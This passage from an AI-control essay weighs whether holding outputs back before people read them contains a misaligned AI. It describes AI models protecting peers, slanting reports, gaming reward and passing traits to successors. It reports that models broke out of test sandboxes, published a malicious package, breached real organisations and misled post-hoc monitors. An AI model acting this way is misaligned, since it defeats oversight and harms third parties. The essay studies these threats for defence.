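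Saving another model brings no obvious reward in the current episode, so these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models pursue only that reward. They don't establish a lasting loyalty either. The companies were invented, and a model trained on a lot of fiction about AIs rescuing one another may have been continuing a familiar story. The models also acted while they were running, so the results don't show whether a model would slant a report to protect a peer if it knew it would be off when people read the report.

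The shutdown argument assumes an AI that works out what each answer will earn it, but a model may also act on habits formed in training. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that training can reward models for appearing to succeed, and that this tendency could carry over into ordinary use. A model with this habit would make the report on liver damage look more thorough than it is even with nothing to gain, so switching it off before anyone reads the report would not help.

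People disagree about how common such habits are. One participant in the discussion in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that a model that always chased reward would be less trustworthy and far more annoying than the models people use every day. Another replies that other users report a different experience. Both could be right, because a model may behave well in a chat and still chase a score in a long coding task that resembles its training.

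### Traits that pass to a successor

An AI can influence a later one without a motive to do so. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained anything but numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed from one model to another in the same way.

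Training the copy to imitate the other model's outputs moves its weights towards that model's weights. Because both models started from the same weights, this also gives the copy traits unrelated to the outputs. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different families.

This matters for any hold that keeps outputs from people but lets a developer use them as training data. Suppose the drug company's report sits unread for a year while the developer trains the AI's successor on a collection of outputs that includes it. If the old AI was misaligned and the two share a base model, some of the misalignment could pass to the successor before any chemist opens the report. A chemist who read the report carefully would not find the problem, just as nobody could see owls in the numbers. One report among millions of documents would have little effect, but a developer may train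 on millions of outputs from the same model. To prevent this, a hold has to keep the outputs out of training data too, at least for models built on the same base.

It also makes a successor a less reliable judge. A newer system that has inherited a preference from the old system may not recognize that preference as a fault in the old system's program. And if it shares the tendency, seen in the peer-preservation experiments, to raise a weak peer's score, it might pass a program it knows is faulty.

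A successor that pursues only its own reward could be a better judge than one loyal to the old system. Redwood Research points out that such a model has no reason to cover for another, because hiding a fault risks its own reward and gains it nothing. The drug company could reward it for each fault it reports that an engineer confirms. But that would give it no reason to report faults too subtle for any engineer to confirm. A company that can choose should probably use a judge from a different model family, which is less likely to have inherited the old system's traits.

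### How to test a particular model

Researchers could settle much of this for a given model by changing what it believes about its future and comparing what it writes. They could use the method of Højmark and colleagues. One copy of the drug company's AI would learn from invented documents that the company deletes the model after every report. Another would learn that the readers of each report decide whether to keep using the model. Both would write reports on the same compounds. If the second copy more often recommended itself for further work or played down its mistakes, it would be writing to influence what happens after the halt.

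With 300 reports from each copy, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of roughly ten percentage points, but they could easily miss rare slanting. Even if none of the 300 reports were slanted, the true rate could be as high as 1%, and a capable AI might slant only the report that mattered most.

Redwood describes another experiment, which it calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own reward inside an isolated computer. The model knows that if it accepts, they may decide not to use it. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, since it loses nothing it values. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may be well behaved, want to stay in use, or not believe the offer. A developer could also have one run of a model report another run's cheating, as in the training on confessions, and see whether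 it hides the cheating even when doing so leaves it worse off.

None of these tests would settle the matter permanently, because a model's goals may change while it is in use. Redwood worries that a model might adopt an ambitious goal by chance during one run and pass it to other runs through shared files or memory. A test result would then apply only to the model as it was when tested. A company that relies on switching the AI off should therefore start each run without notes from earlier ones, so that the system it switches off is as close as possible to the one it tested.

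## Does a late reading without conversation weaken persuasion?

Halting the drug company's AI before anyone opens its report stops it from answering a chemist's doubts, but any slant in the text remains. In experiments so far, a fixed text has kept about two-thirds of the persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI, and sometimes more, at least when researchers measured opinions straight afterwards.

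### Conversation against a fixed text

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of AI conversation with a written message, part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI instructed to change their minds, and rated it again. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word message written by the same model.

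Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points more than text written by GPT-4o did, making them 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the texts moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. The text therefore had 71% of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o (1/1.41) and 66% for GPT-4.5 (1/1.52).

Some of the loss probably comes from the shorter text rather than the missing replies. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while 200 words take about a minute to read, so the people who talked to the AI saw much more argument.

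In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 903 American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-5.2 then argued against the theory, either in a dialogue or in a single message that addressed those reasons. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. The message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. The single message is quite close to a held report, because the AI knew about its reader when it wrote but could not respond to the reader's reaction.

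Two other experiments found no clear difference between reading a message and having a conversation, but neither could have reliably detected a modest one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 argue with 3,681 Americans about immigration or schools. One generic message moved opinion about as much as a six-turn conversation. All the effects were between roughly 2.5 and 4 points, so a 30% loss of persuasion without conversation would have been about 1 point, and the design could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) was a smaller study in Hebrew, with 50 people in each group. Participants changed 18.4% of their answers after reading GPT-4's paragraphs and 19.2% after chatting with it on Telegram.

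| Study | Effect of the text | Effect of the conversation | Share the text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | about 7.2 points | about 10.1 points | 71% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | about 6.9 points | about 10.5 points | 66% |
| Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 10.3 points more than the unrelated chat | 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat | 79% |
| Havin and Kleinman, GPT-4 | 18.4% of answers changed | 19.2% of answers changed | 96% |

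The last row is weak evidence because the groups were small and some people would have changed their answers anyway. Based on the other three rows, a hold that rules out conversation removes roughly a fifth to a third of the immediate effect.

A text can also do better than a chatbot. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents to read government leaflets, chat with GPT-4o for at least three minutes, or do neither. The leaflets raised parents' intention to vaccinate against HPV, a virus that causes several cancers, by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The ordinary chatbot raised it by 0.48 and a chattier version by 0.33. Health agencies wrote the leaflets, so the trial can't isolate the effect of conversation, but it shows that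 a text can persuade without an author who can reply.

Adapting to the reader also seems to matter less than people feared. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models information about each participant, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues found that messages tailored to a particular person did no better than generic ones.

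### How much of the work facts do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although their firm had spent years collecting for that charity.

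The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. To see whether this explained the AI's advantage, the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. But the limit changed both length and speed, so the experiment doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the difference.

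In an earlier experiment with 1,290 people and GPT-4, Costello and colleagues varied the content more directly. The ordinary dialogue lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points, but the drop was only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. When told to inform people rather than persuade them, the AI was much less friendly but lowered belief by 11.6 points. Halving the length of its replies did not detectably weaken the effect, although the experiment could have missed a loss of up to about half the effect.

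Holding back a text doesn't change its facts and arguments. The company's 40-page report has room for many more than 37 claims, so results from a 200-word text may understate how much of the persuasive effect a report would keep. But a chatbot can choose facts that address a particular reader's doubts, and readers often give up on long reports. Experiments with texts of one page or less can't show whether a report's extra room for claims outweighs these disadvantages.

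A fixed text gives the defenders time to check its claims, an advantage these experiments didn't measure. Participants in the 2026 study were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05), and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. In a live conversation, the next claim arrives before anyone can look up the last, but a toxicologist can check every claim in a held report before the chemists see any of them. If factual claims account for most of the persuasion, removing the false ones should help more than preventing the AI from conversing. Checking won't help against a report that misleads by leaving out true facts.

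### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

Halting the AI also prevents it from returning to a subject repeatedly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much more persuasive this repetition makes an AI. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks, at first without any attempt to persuade them. Then, for eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

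The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true shift could be zero.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This scarcity doesn't fully explain the weak persuasion, because even among users who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those who encountered it more often were no more persuaded.

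Part of the gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose last opening for the topic came within a day of the survey, the estimated effect of encountering the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This comparison is rough because those people weren't a random group.

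Persistence therefore added very little to the AI's persuasiveness here, so a hold that removes it may not weaken persuasion much. The fall from 21 points to 1 does not measure the benefit of a hold, however, because a chemist who opens a report on liver damage is already thinking about its subject, like the people in the open conversation, even if the report's slant is as discreet as the covert chatbot's.

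Another test on the same platform comes closer to the chemist's position. Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced account or a favourable one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of hints. A slanted account therefore worked fairly well on people who had come to discuss the subject.

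### Waiting before reading

A hold adds a delay between when the AI writes an output and when people read it. People can also wait between reading and deciding, or form their own view before they see the AI's advice. These measures work differently, so evidence that one works often doesn't show that another does.

None of the persuasion experiments compared people who read an AI text immediately with people who read the same text a month later, so the effect of a delay mostly has to be inferred. Storing a text doesn't change its words. The vaccine leaflets came from an agency's files and weren't written for any particular parent, but they were still persuasive. Some of the messages that worry Hippke and Learned would be dangerous no matter when someone read them.

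Waiting can weaken a text that depends on circumstances at the time of writing. If the report urges the company to order a reagent by Friday, before a rival does, that pressure is gone when the chemists read it a month later. Arguments aimed at one chemist's current worries may also lose force, though the small gains from personalization suggest that this would make the report only slightly less persuasive. If a report relies on facts about molecules, a month's delay should hardly affect how convincing it is.

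### Waiting between reading and deciding

The effects of persuasion fade after people read or hear an argument, but at very different rates. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people answered again after five to ten months, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months, when participants received a new bonus to give away. The favourable account of social media kept about 60% of its effect for three weeks.

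The effects of persuasion lasted longer in some studies than in others. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of how AI voices affected the party preferences of more than 3,800 people. A week later, the effects of both conversations and audio clips were close to zero. But in the first conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, published in 2024, the drop in belief had not faded substantially two months after the dialogue. Those dialogues mostly corrected people with accurate evidence, which may have a more lasting effect than one side of a political argument.

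Taken at face value, the one-month figures suggest that waiting after reading reduces persuasion more than removing conversation does. If a conversation shifts opinion by 10 points, a text might shift it by 7. If about 40% of that shift remains after a month, a reader who waits that long before deciding is still shifted by roughly 3 points. Replacing conversation with text removes about 30% of the conversation's effect, and waiting then removes about 60% of the text's effect.

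The calculation assumes that the effect of a text fades as fast as the effect of a conversation, and it may fade more slowly. In the vaccine trial, neither chatbot had a detectable effect after 45 days, but the leaflets still had a modest one. A chemist who read the report in May and has to choose a compound in June will also probably reread it then, which renews whatever effect it had. The wait works best if the chemists base their choice on evidence they gathered themselves in the meantime.

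Consumer law already uses such waits. In the United States, a federal cooling-off rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales, so they can reconsider after the salesperson has left. But the buyer has already agreed to the purchase and must act to undo it. The drug company could instead require somebody to confirm the decision after the wait before it takes effect. Going by the experiments above, three days would also be too short for most of a text's effect to fade.

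Time can even make an AI's message more persuasive. In the sleeper effect, a message gains force as people forget why they distrusted it. *Opinion Dynamics Model with Bounded Confidence and the Sleeper Effect* traces the finding to Carl Hovland's work on the wartime film *The Battle of Britain*. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* gives the usual explanation, which is that people stop connecting the message with the reason to doubt it. In that paper, warning labels on fake news helped only briefly. A chemist might later remember the claim that compound 14 is safe for the liver but forget that it came from a system nobody trusted.

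Whether people learn the reason for doubt before or after the message seems to matter. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found a stronger sleeper effect when it came after. *The continued influence effect and situation models* builds on the same idea. If people learn early that a source is unreliable, the doubt should shape their understanding of the events, whereas a late warning stays separate from that understanding and may lose its influence within 45 minutes. The company should therefore put its warning at the front of the report, and preferably beside each doubtful claim too.

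Warning people in advance does not prevent persuasion. When Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from the usual 10.9.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

A company can also withhold the AI's advice until each person has written down their own answer. The chemists might rank the 20 most promising compounds and hand in their lists before opening the report. Unlike in a silent trial, they would see the AI's ranking in time to change their minds.

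Already having an opinion is not enough to protect people from persuasion. In nearly all the persuasion experiments, participants recorded their views before the AI argued with them, and many changed those views anyway. These experiments lack a comparison group that saw the argument before recording its views.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of slowing down 199 people who were making decisions with an AI's help. One design asked people for their own decision before showing the AI's, and another made them wait for the AI's suggestion. Together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that adopts them should expect complaints.

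People may also become more resistant to good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The group was small, but the result suggests that committing to an answer makes people stick to it without necessarily improving their judgment.

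This trade-off may be acceptable to the drug company when it seriously doubts the AI's motives, because it then has more to lose from following bad advice than from ignoring good advice. The method is also limited by what the chemists can judge on their own. They can rank 20 compounds without help, but they would hardly need the report if they could form a sound view of everything in it.

### Precautions for the people who read

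Some AI safety researchers have proposed precautions against an AI that is more persuasive than any human. The most elaborate would let only a few designated readers have contact with a new model. They would have no access to its weights and no power to change code or permissions, and the company would never move them to a job with such powers. They would work in pairs, chosen for their different backgrounds, and one would approve each of the AI's messages before the other saw it. The company would also screen them for psychological stability every few months.

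Separating reading from power limits what a persuaded person can do, which is useful even if every reader is eventually persuaded, but it doesn't make anyone harder to persuade. Using pairs of readers is meant to reduce the chance that both are persuaded. In the conspiracy experiment, 17% of the people who began on the believing side of the scale ended on the other side after a single message. If two readers reacted independently, both would switch in about 3% of cases (0.17 × 0.17). But they read the same words, so the true figure would probably be between 3% and 17%.

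Somebody with power must eventually act on what the readers report. The proposal assumes that being persuaded doesn't make a reader more persuasive, so the AI's influence stops with that person. This assumption looks weak if persuasion works mainly through facts, because a reader can repeat the facts to a manager. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might persuade as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence, and the designated reader of a slanted report has that evidence in writing.

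Another proposal is to have a weaker model paraphrase everything the AI writes. This should destroy hidden signals and any effect that depends on exact wording, but it should do much less against ordinary persuasion, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the facts. The conspiracy experiments support this, because removing the AI's warmth and rapport did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness. In Havin and Kleinman's study, a second model rewrote each of the chatbot's messages before it reached the participant, and people still changed about a fifth of their answers. However, this wasn't a fair test of paraphrase as a defence, because the second model wasn't weaker and its rewriting was meant to match the participant's style.

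A paraphrase would protect people better if it left out parts of the report. For example, the weaker model could list the report's claims without the argument that connects them, or drop every unconfirmed claim. The company would lose some of what it paid for and would have to trust the weaker model to choose what to keep.

Limits on time and quantity have been tested most directly. One proposal allows less than one message every four minutes and requires an hour's break after each hour of contact. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed and shortened an AI's messages, which reduced its persuasive effect by about 30%, but the AI remained as persuasive as a coached debater. A time limit makes less sense for a finished report. The vaccine leaflets influenced parents who were required to spend only three minutes on them, and a chemist in a hurry has less chance to check a claim or ask a colleague.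 It would probably be wiser to limit how much of the report each person reads and give them plenty of time to read it.

Choosing readers who are sceptical of AI seems to weaken persuasion a little. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that dialogues with AI worked better on those who trusted AI more, but the effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust.

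No one has tested the full arrangement with designated readers. One suggested experiment would replace the human reader with a weaker AI and train a stronger one to steer it towards chosen conclusions. Researchers could then add paraphrase, pairs or time limits and see which made the steering harder. However, the stronger AI might succeed by finding odd strings of text that confuse the weaker one, in which case researchers would learn little about people.

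All the evidence on human readers comes from current persuaders and ordinary topics, such as taxes, vaccines, charity and well-known conspiracy theories. Most participants were paid online volunteers, and researchers had told the AI what to argue. A much more capable AI might gain more from conversation, because it could learn more from each reply. Or it might predict its reader so well that it hardly needed the replies, and a fixed text would then be nearly as persuasive as a conversation. The advantage of conversation grew from 41% with GPT-4o to 52% with GPT-4.5, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

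Changing people's opinions also doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to act. In the vaccine trial, neither the leaflets nor the chatbots increased the number of parents who reported having their child vaccinated. The share of persuasion that a text keeps could therefore be quite different when the outcome is whether the drug company's chemists make the compound.

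## Does harmful code show itself while it is held?

Engineers can learn things about a program that chemists can't learn about a report, because they can run the program isolated from real systems. They can also read it, scan it for signs of malice, and sometimes prove that it will never do certain things. How much this reveals depends on the fault. If the drug company's 2,000-line program copies files to an outside address, it has to open a connection, which engineers can watch for. Quietly raising the scores of one family of compounds is harder to detect because it takes only arithmetic, which a scoring program does anyway.

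### Reading and scanning

One engineer could read 2,000 lines in a day or two. Reading works best for finding code unrelated to the program's task. A program that scores molecules doesn't need to check the date or contact the internet, so a line that does either stands out. Sabotage in the arithmetic is much harder to recognize. If the program lowers the predicted liver damage by 8% whenever a molecule contains a certain ring, an engineer who doesn't know the chemistry can't tell whether that is sabotage or a sensible correction.

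Scanners are programs that search code for signs of malice. The best measurements of how well they work come from tests on packages, ready-made software that programmers download from a public registry and build into their own programs. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 scanners on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The table gives results for six versions of these scanners. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts and percentages.

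| Scanner | Method | Malicious packages found | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, code only | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 99% | 86% |
| Packj, with sandbox | Runs the package and records what it does | 95% | 64% |
| GuardDog | Follows data from sensitive sources to the network | 90% | 2.5% |
| SAP, XGBoost version | Machine learning on statistical features | 84% | 4% |
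| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 94% | 1.5% |

The results differ so much because harmful and harmless programs use the same operating system functions. The function that starts another program can run a routine build step or give an intruder control of the computer. A scanner that flags every use of such functions catches nearly all malware but also flags most harmless packages, while one that flags only strong evidence of intent misses a lot of malware.

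SocketAI and IntelGuard both ran on the language model GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard found more than twice as much malware because it first retrieves similar known cases for the model to compare. Today's models are far more capable, so a scanner built on one of them would probably do better than either.

The figures may still overstate how well scanners would do against a misaligned AI. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules account for over 90% of its detections, which suggests that most npm malware follows a few familiar patterns. Code from a misaligned AI need not follow them. Even IntelGuard detected only 62.5% of packages that tamper with web pages, compared with 98.5% of packages that send data out. These scanners also weren't built to detect an 8% correction in the wrong place.

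Scanners also help people decide which parts of the code to read. To confirm which packages were malicious, three specialists looked at the parts that two scanners had marked. They reviewed 7,787 packages in about 287 hours of work, or just over two minutes each, and rejected 1,367 that earlier collections had labelled malicious.

A company can use a more sensitive scanner than a registry can because it has fewer packages to check. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner with a different setting for each. On 91,949 packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python, it found about 2.5 malicious packages a day over 37 days and raised 2 false alarms a day. The researchers made it far more sensitive for a company that used about 1,600 packages, and it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day. The drug company has one program to examine, so its engineers can look into every alarm. Scanning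 is also fast. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds on average for packages of about 3,000 lines, so scanning alone justifies a hold of minutes, not weeks.

### Why a clean test run proves little

Running the program in a sandbox shows what it does, even if its code looks harmless. Engineers can record every file it opens and every connection it tries to make, and chemists can compare its scores with laboratory results they already have. If the program copies files out on every run, one run is enough to catch it. If it strongly favours a whole family of compounds, testing it on a few hundred compounds with known effects should reveal that.

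But a test covers only the conditions the testers supply, and some harm depends on a particular date, place or input. Suppose the program gives a false score for a fraction q of compounds. The chance that n randomly chosen compounds all get correct scores is (1 − q)ⁿ. After 3,000 correct scores, the testers can be 95% confident that q is below 0.1%, which still allows almost 1,000 false scores in a library of a million compounds. If the fault affects only one compound in the million, 3,000 tests have a 0.3% chance of including it.

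Testing takes much longer when several conditions matter at once. Ten years of dates, 200 countries and a million compounds make 730 billion combinations, which would take 23 years to test at 1,000 a second. Extending the hold from one month to three would still leave almost all of them untested.

No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is harmful. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that this limit applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It can still be possible to prove that a particular program is harmless, and a cautious company can reject any program it can't decide about.

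The company can often do better by restricting the program permanently. It could keep the program in the sandbox after the tests, with no network connection and a clock that always shows the same date. A fault triggered by any other date would never occur. If the chemists care only about their own library of a million compounds, the engineers could run the program once on all of them, hand over the table of scores and never run it again. Some scores might still be wrong, and the chemists would need laboratory tests to find out which, but the program could no longer do anything else.

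Honest mistakes can stay hidden for years when nobody is looking for them specifically. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable version on npm and the publication of the vulnerability. If flaws came to light at a steady rate, about 1% of them would surface in the first month. The data leave out flaws that nobody has published yet, so the true median may be longer. A company that pays people to test one program should find flaws much faster.

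### Seven days for every new package

Cooldowns are the best natural experiment on waiting, because most people who use them do nothing during the wait. RubyGems' *Cool down before you install* (2026), from the registry for the Ruby language, explains the mechanism. An attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a malicious version of a package, and everyone who installs the package without a cooldown in the next few minutes gets that version. An installer with a cooldown instead picks a version that has been public long enough. If the registry removes the malicious version before the wait ends, the people who waited never receive it.

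Attacks of this kind spread fast. The security firm Huntress saw the first infection from a malicious version of axios, a popular JavaScript package, 89 seconds after that version was published (Jurković). But registries and maintainers also remove such versions fast. The following times come from Jurković, GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* (for chalk and debug), and Willison (2026) (for the first LiteLLM attack).

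| Package | Date | Time online |
|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and others | September 2025 | about 2 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 2026 | 46 minutes |
| axios | March 2026 | about 3 hours |
| Lightning | April 2026 | 42 minutes |
| TanStack | May 2026 | 4 hours 35 minutes |
| keyv | August 2026 | about 1 hour 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes |

Short attacks can still reach many people. Willison cites a count of 46,996 downloads of the two LiteLLM versions in those 46 minutes. According to Google, axios has over 100 million downloads a week, and the attack affected Google's customers in at least 13 countries.

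*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the most careful figures. It reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages, 41 releases in all. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 (88%), and a seven-day wait 40 (98%). Three days would have worked as well as seven, because no release with a known removal time stayed online for more than 2.5 days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown, so there is no evidence that even a 14-day wait would have kept it out.

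This supports GitHub's choice in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days unless a project changes the setting. Projects that set their own delay before then usually chose a longer one. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects. About 64% of their general delays were seven days.

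A cooldown also has to cover every way a package can arrive. Jurković's company enforces its cooldown at a gate between its computers and the public registries, because a setting in one project's files doesn't protect a colleague's laptop.

All these figures describe attacks that somebody noticed and documented, so they probably make waiting look more effective than it is. Some malicious packages last far longer than any cooldown people would tolerate. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports on eight npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Obscurity probably helped these packages escape detection, but it also limited their downloads. In about three years, the eight packages together had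 fewer downloads than the two LiteLLM versions had in 46 minutes.

GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. A cooldown may help more against a compromised build system than GitHub suggests, since the malicious TanStack versions came through the project's own release pipeline and were removed within five hours. Attackers may also become more patient. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that more package tools added cooldowns than any other feature in the summer of 2026, so attackers had little reason to plan around them during most of the years the data cover.

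A cooldown works because many other people receive the same file and because most attackers do their harm right away. But nobody else has a copy of the drug company's program, and a misaligned AI that wanted the program to cause harm would have no reason to make it do so on the first day. So the company can't expect a seven-day wait to keep out 98% of sabotage.

### If everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first. If everybody waited seven days, there would be no early victims to raise the alarm, and an attack might begin seven days later.

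The usual reply is that scanners don't wait. In a forum discussion of that essay, one participant pointed out that organisations that scan new packages detected the attacks on LiteLLM and Trivy without anyone having to fall victim. Jurković's timelines partly support the reply. The security firm StepSecurity reported the TanStack attack 26 minutes after the first malicious version appeared, but in the Lightning attack, the project's own community raised the alarm. If everyone waited, most attacks would probably still be discovered in time, and a few would last longer.

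The essay argues that it would be better for registries to hold every new release before anyone can install it. Debian, a free operating system, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. Scanners and volunteer testers could examine a release during the hold. The registry could also notify the maintainers, who would know at once if they hadn't published it. The hold would protect people who never set up a cooldown, without relying on any of them to install a harmful release before the problem is noticed.

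Waiting also delays repairs. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* argues that cooldowns obstruct updates that fix known vulnerabilities, and that those vulnerabilities are the more common danger. Toolmakers have responded with exceptions. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, and Nesbitt reports that Dependabot, Renovate and Hex each added a way to skip the wait when someone has published a relevant security warning.

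An exception for security fixes depends on how reliably a fix can be told from an attack. Santos-Grueiro tested a different safeguard, which rejects any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. It blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. Fourteen of those failures came from a single genuine security fix, which looked like an attacker's release because a maintainer had published it by hand.

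### When the AI acts before the hold begins

Holding back an output does not stop an AI from acting while it is still working. In 2026, several models acted this way in tests that their developers believed were sealed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. In three incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

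The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Inside the exercise, the model found instructions telling employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them. The model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. Waiting seven days before installing a new package would have protected an ordinary user, but a scanner that installs packages without waiting needs a secure sandbox.

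Nobody noticed the incidents for months. The earliest of the three dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The records of these runs existed throughout, but Anthropic only began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed a similar one.

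Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models appeared to believe that everything they reached was simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

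Inspecting an AI's work afterwards can miss harmful behaviour. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The monitors could not have conversed with the model, so fixed text was enough to mislead them. Monitors that watch a run live and can block actions caught such behaviour reliably.

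The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the drug company's AI works for a week. The company therefore has to isolate the machine and test the isolation before the run starts, then watch the run as it happens. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred in properly isolated environments.

Isolation can also fail when people configure it correctly. In the case that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Testers also sometimes give a model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 had such access and took unauthorized actions online.

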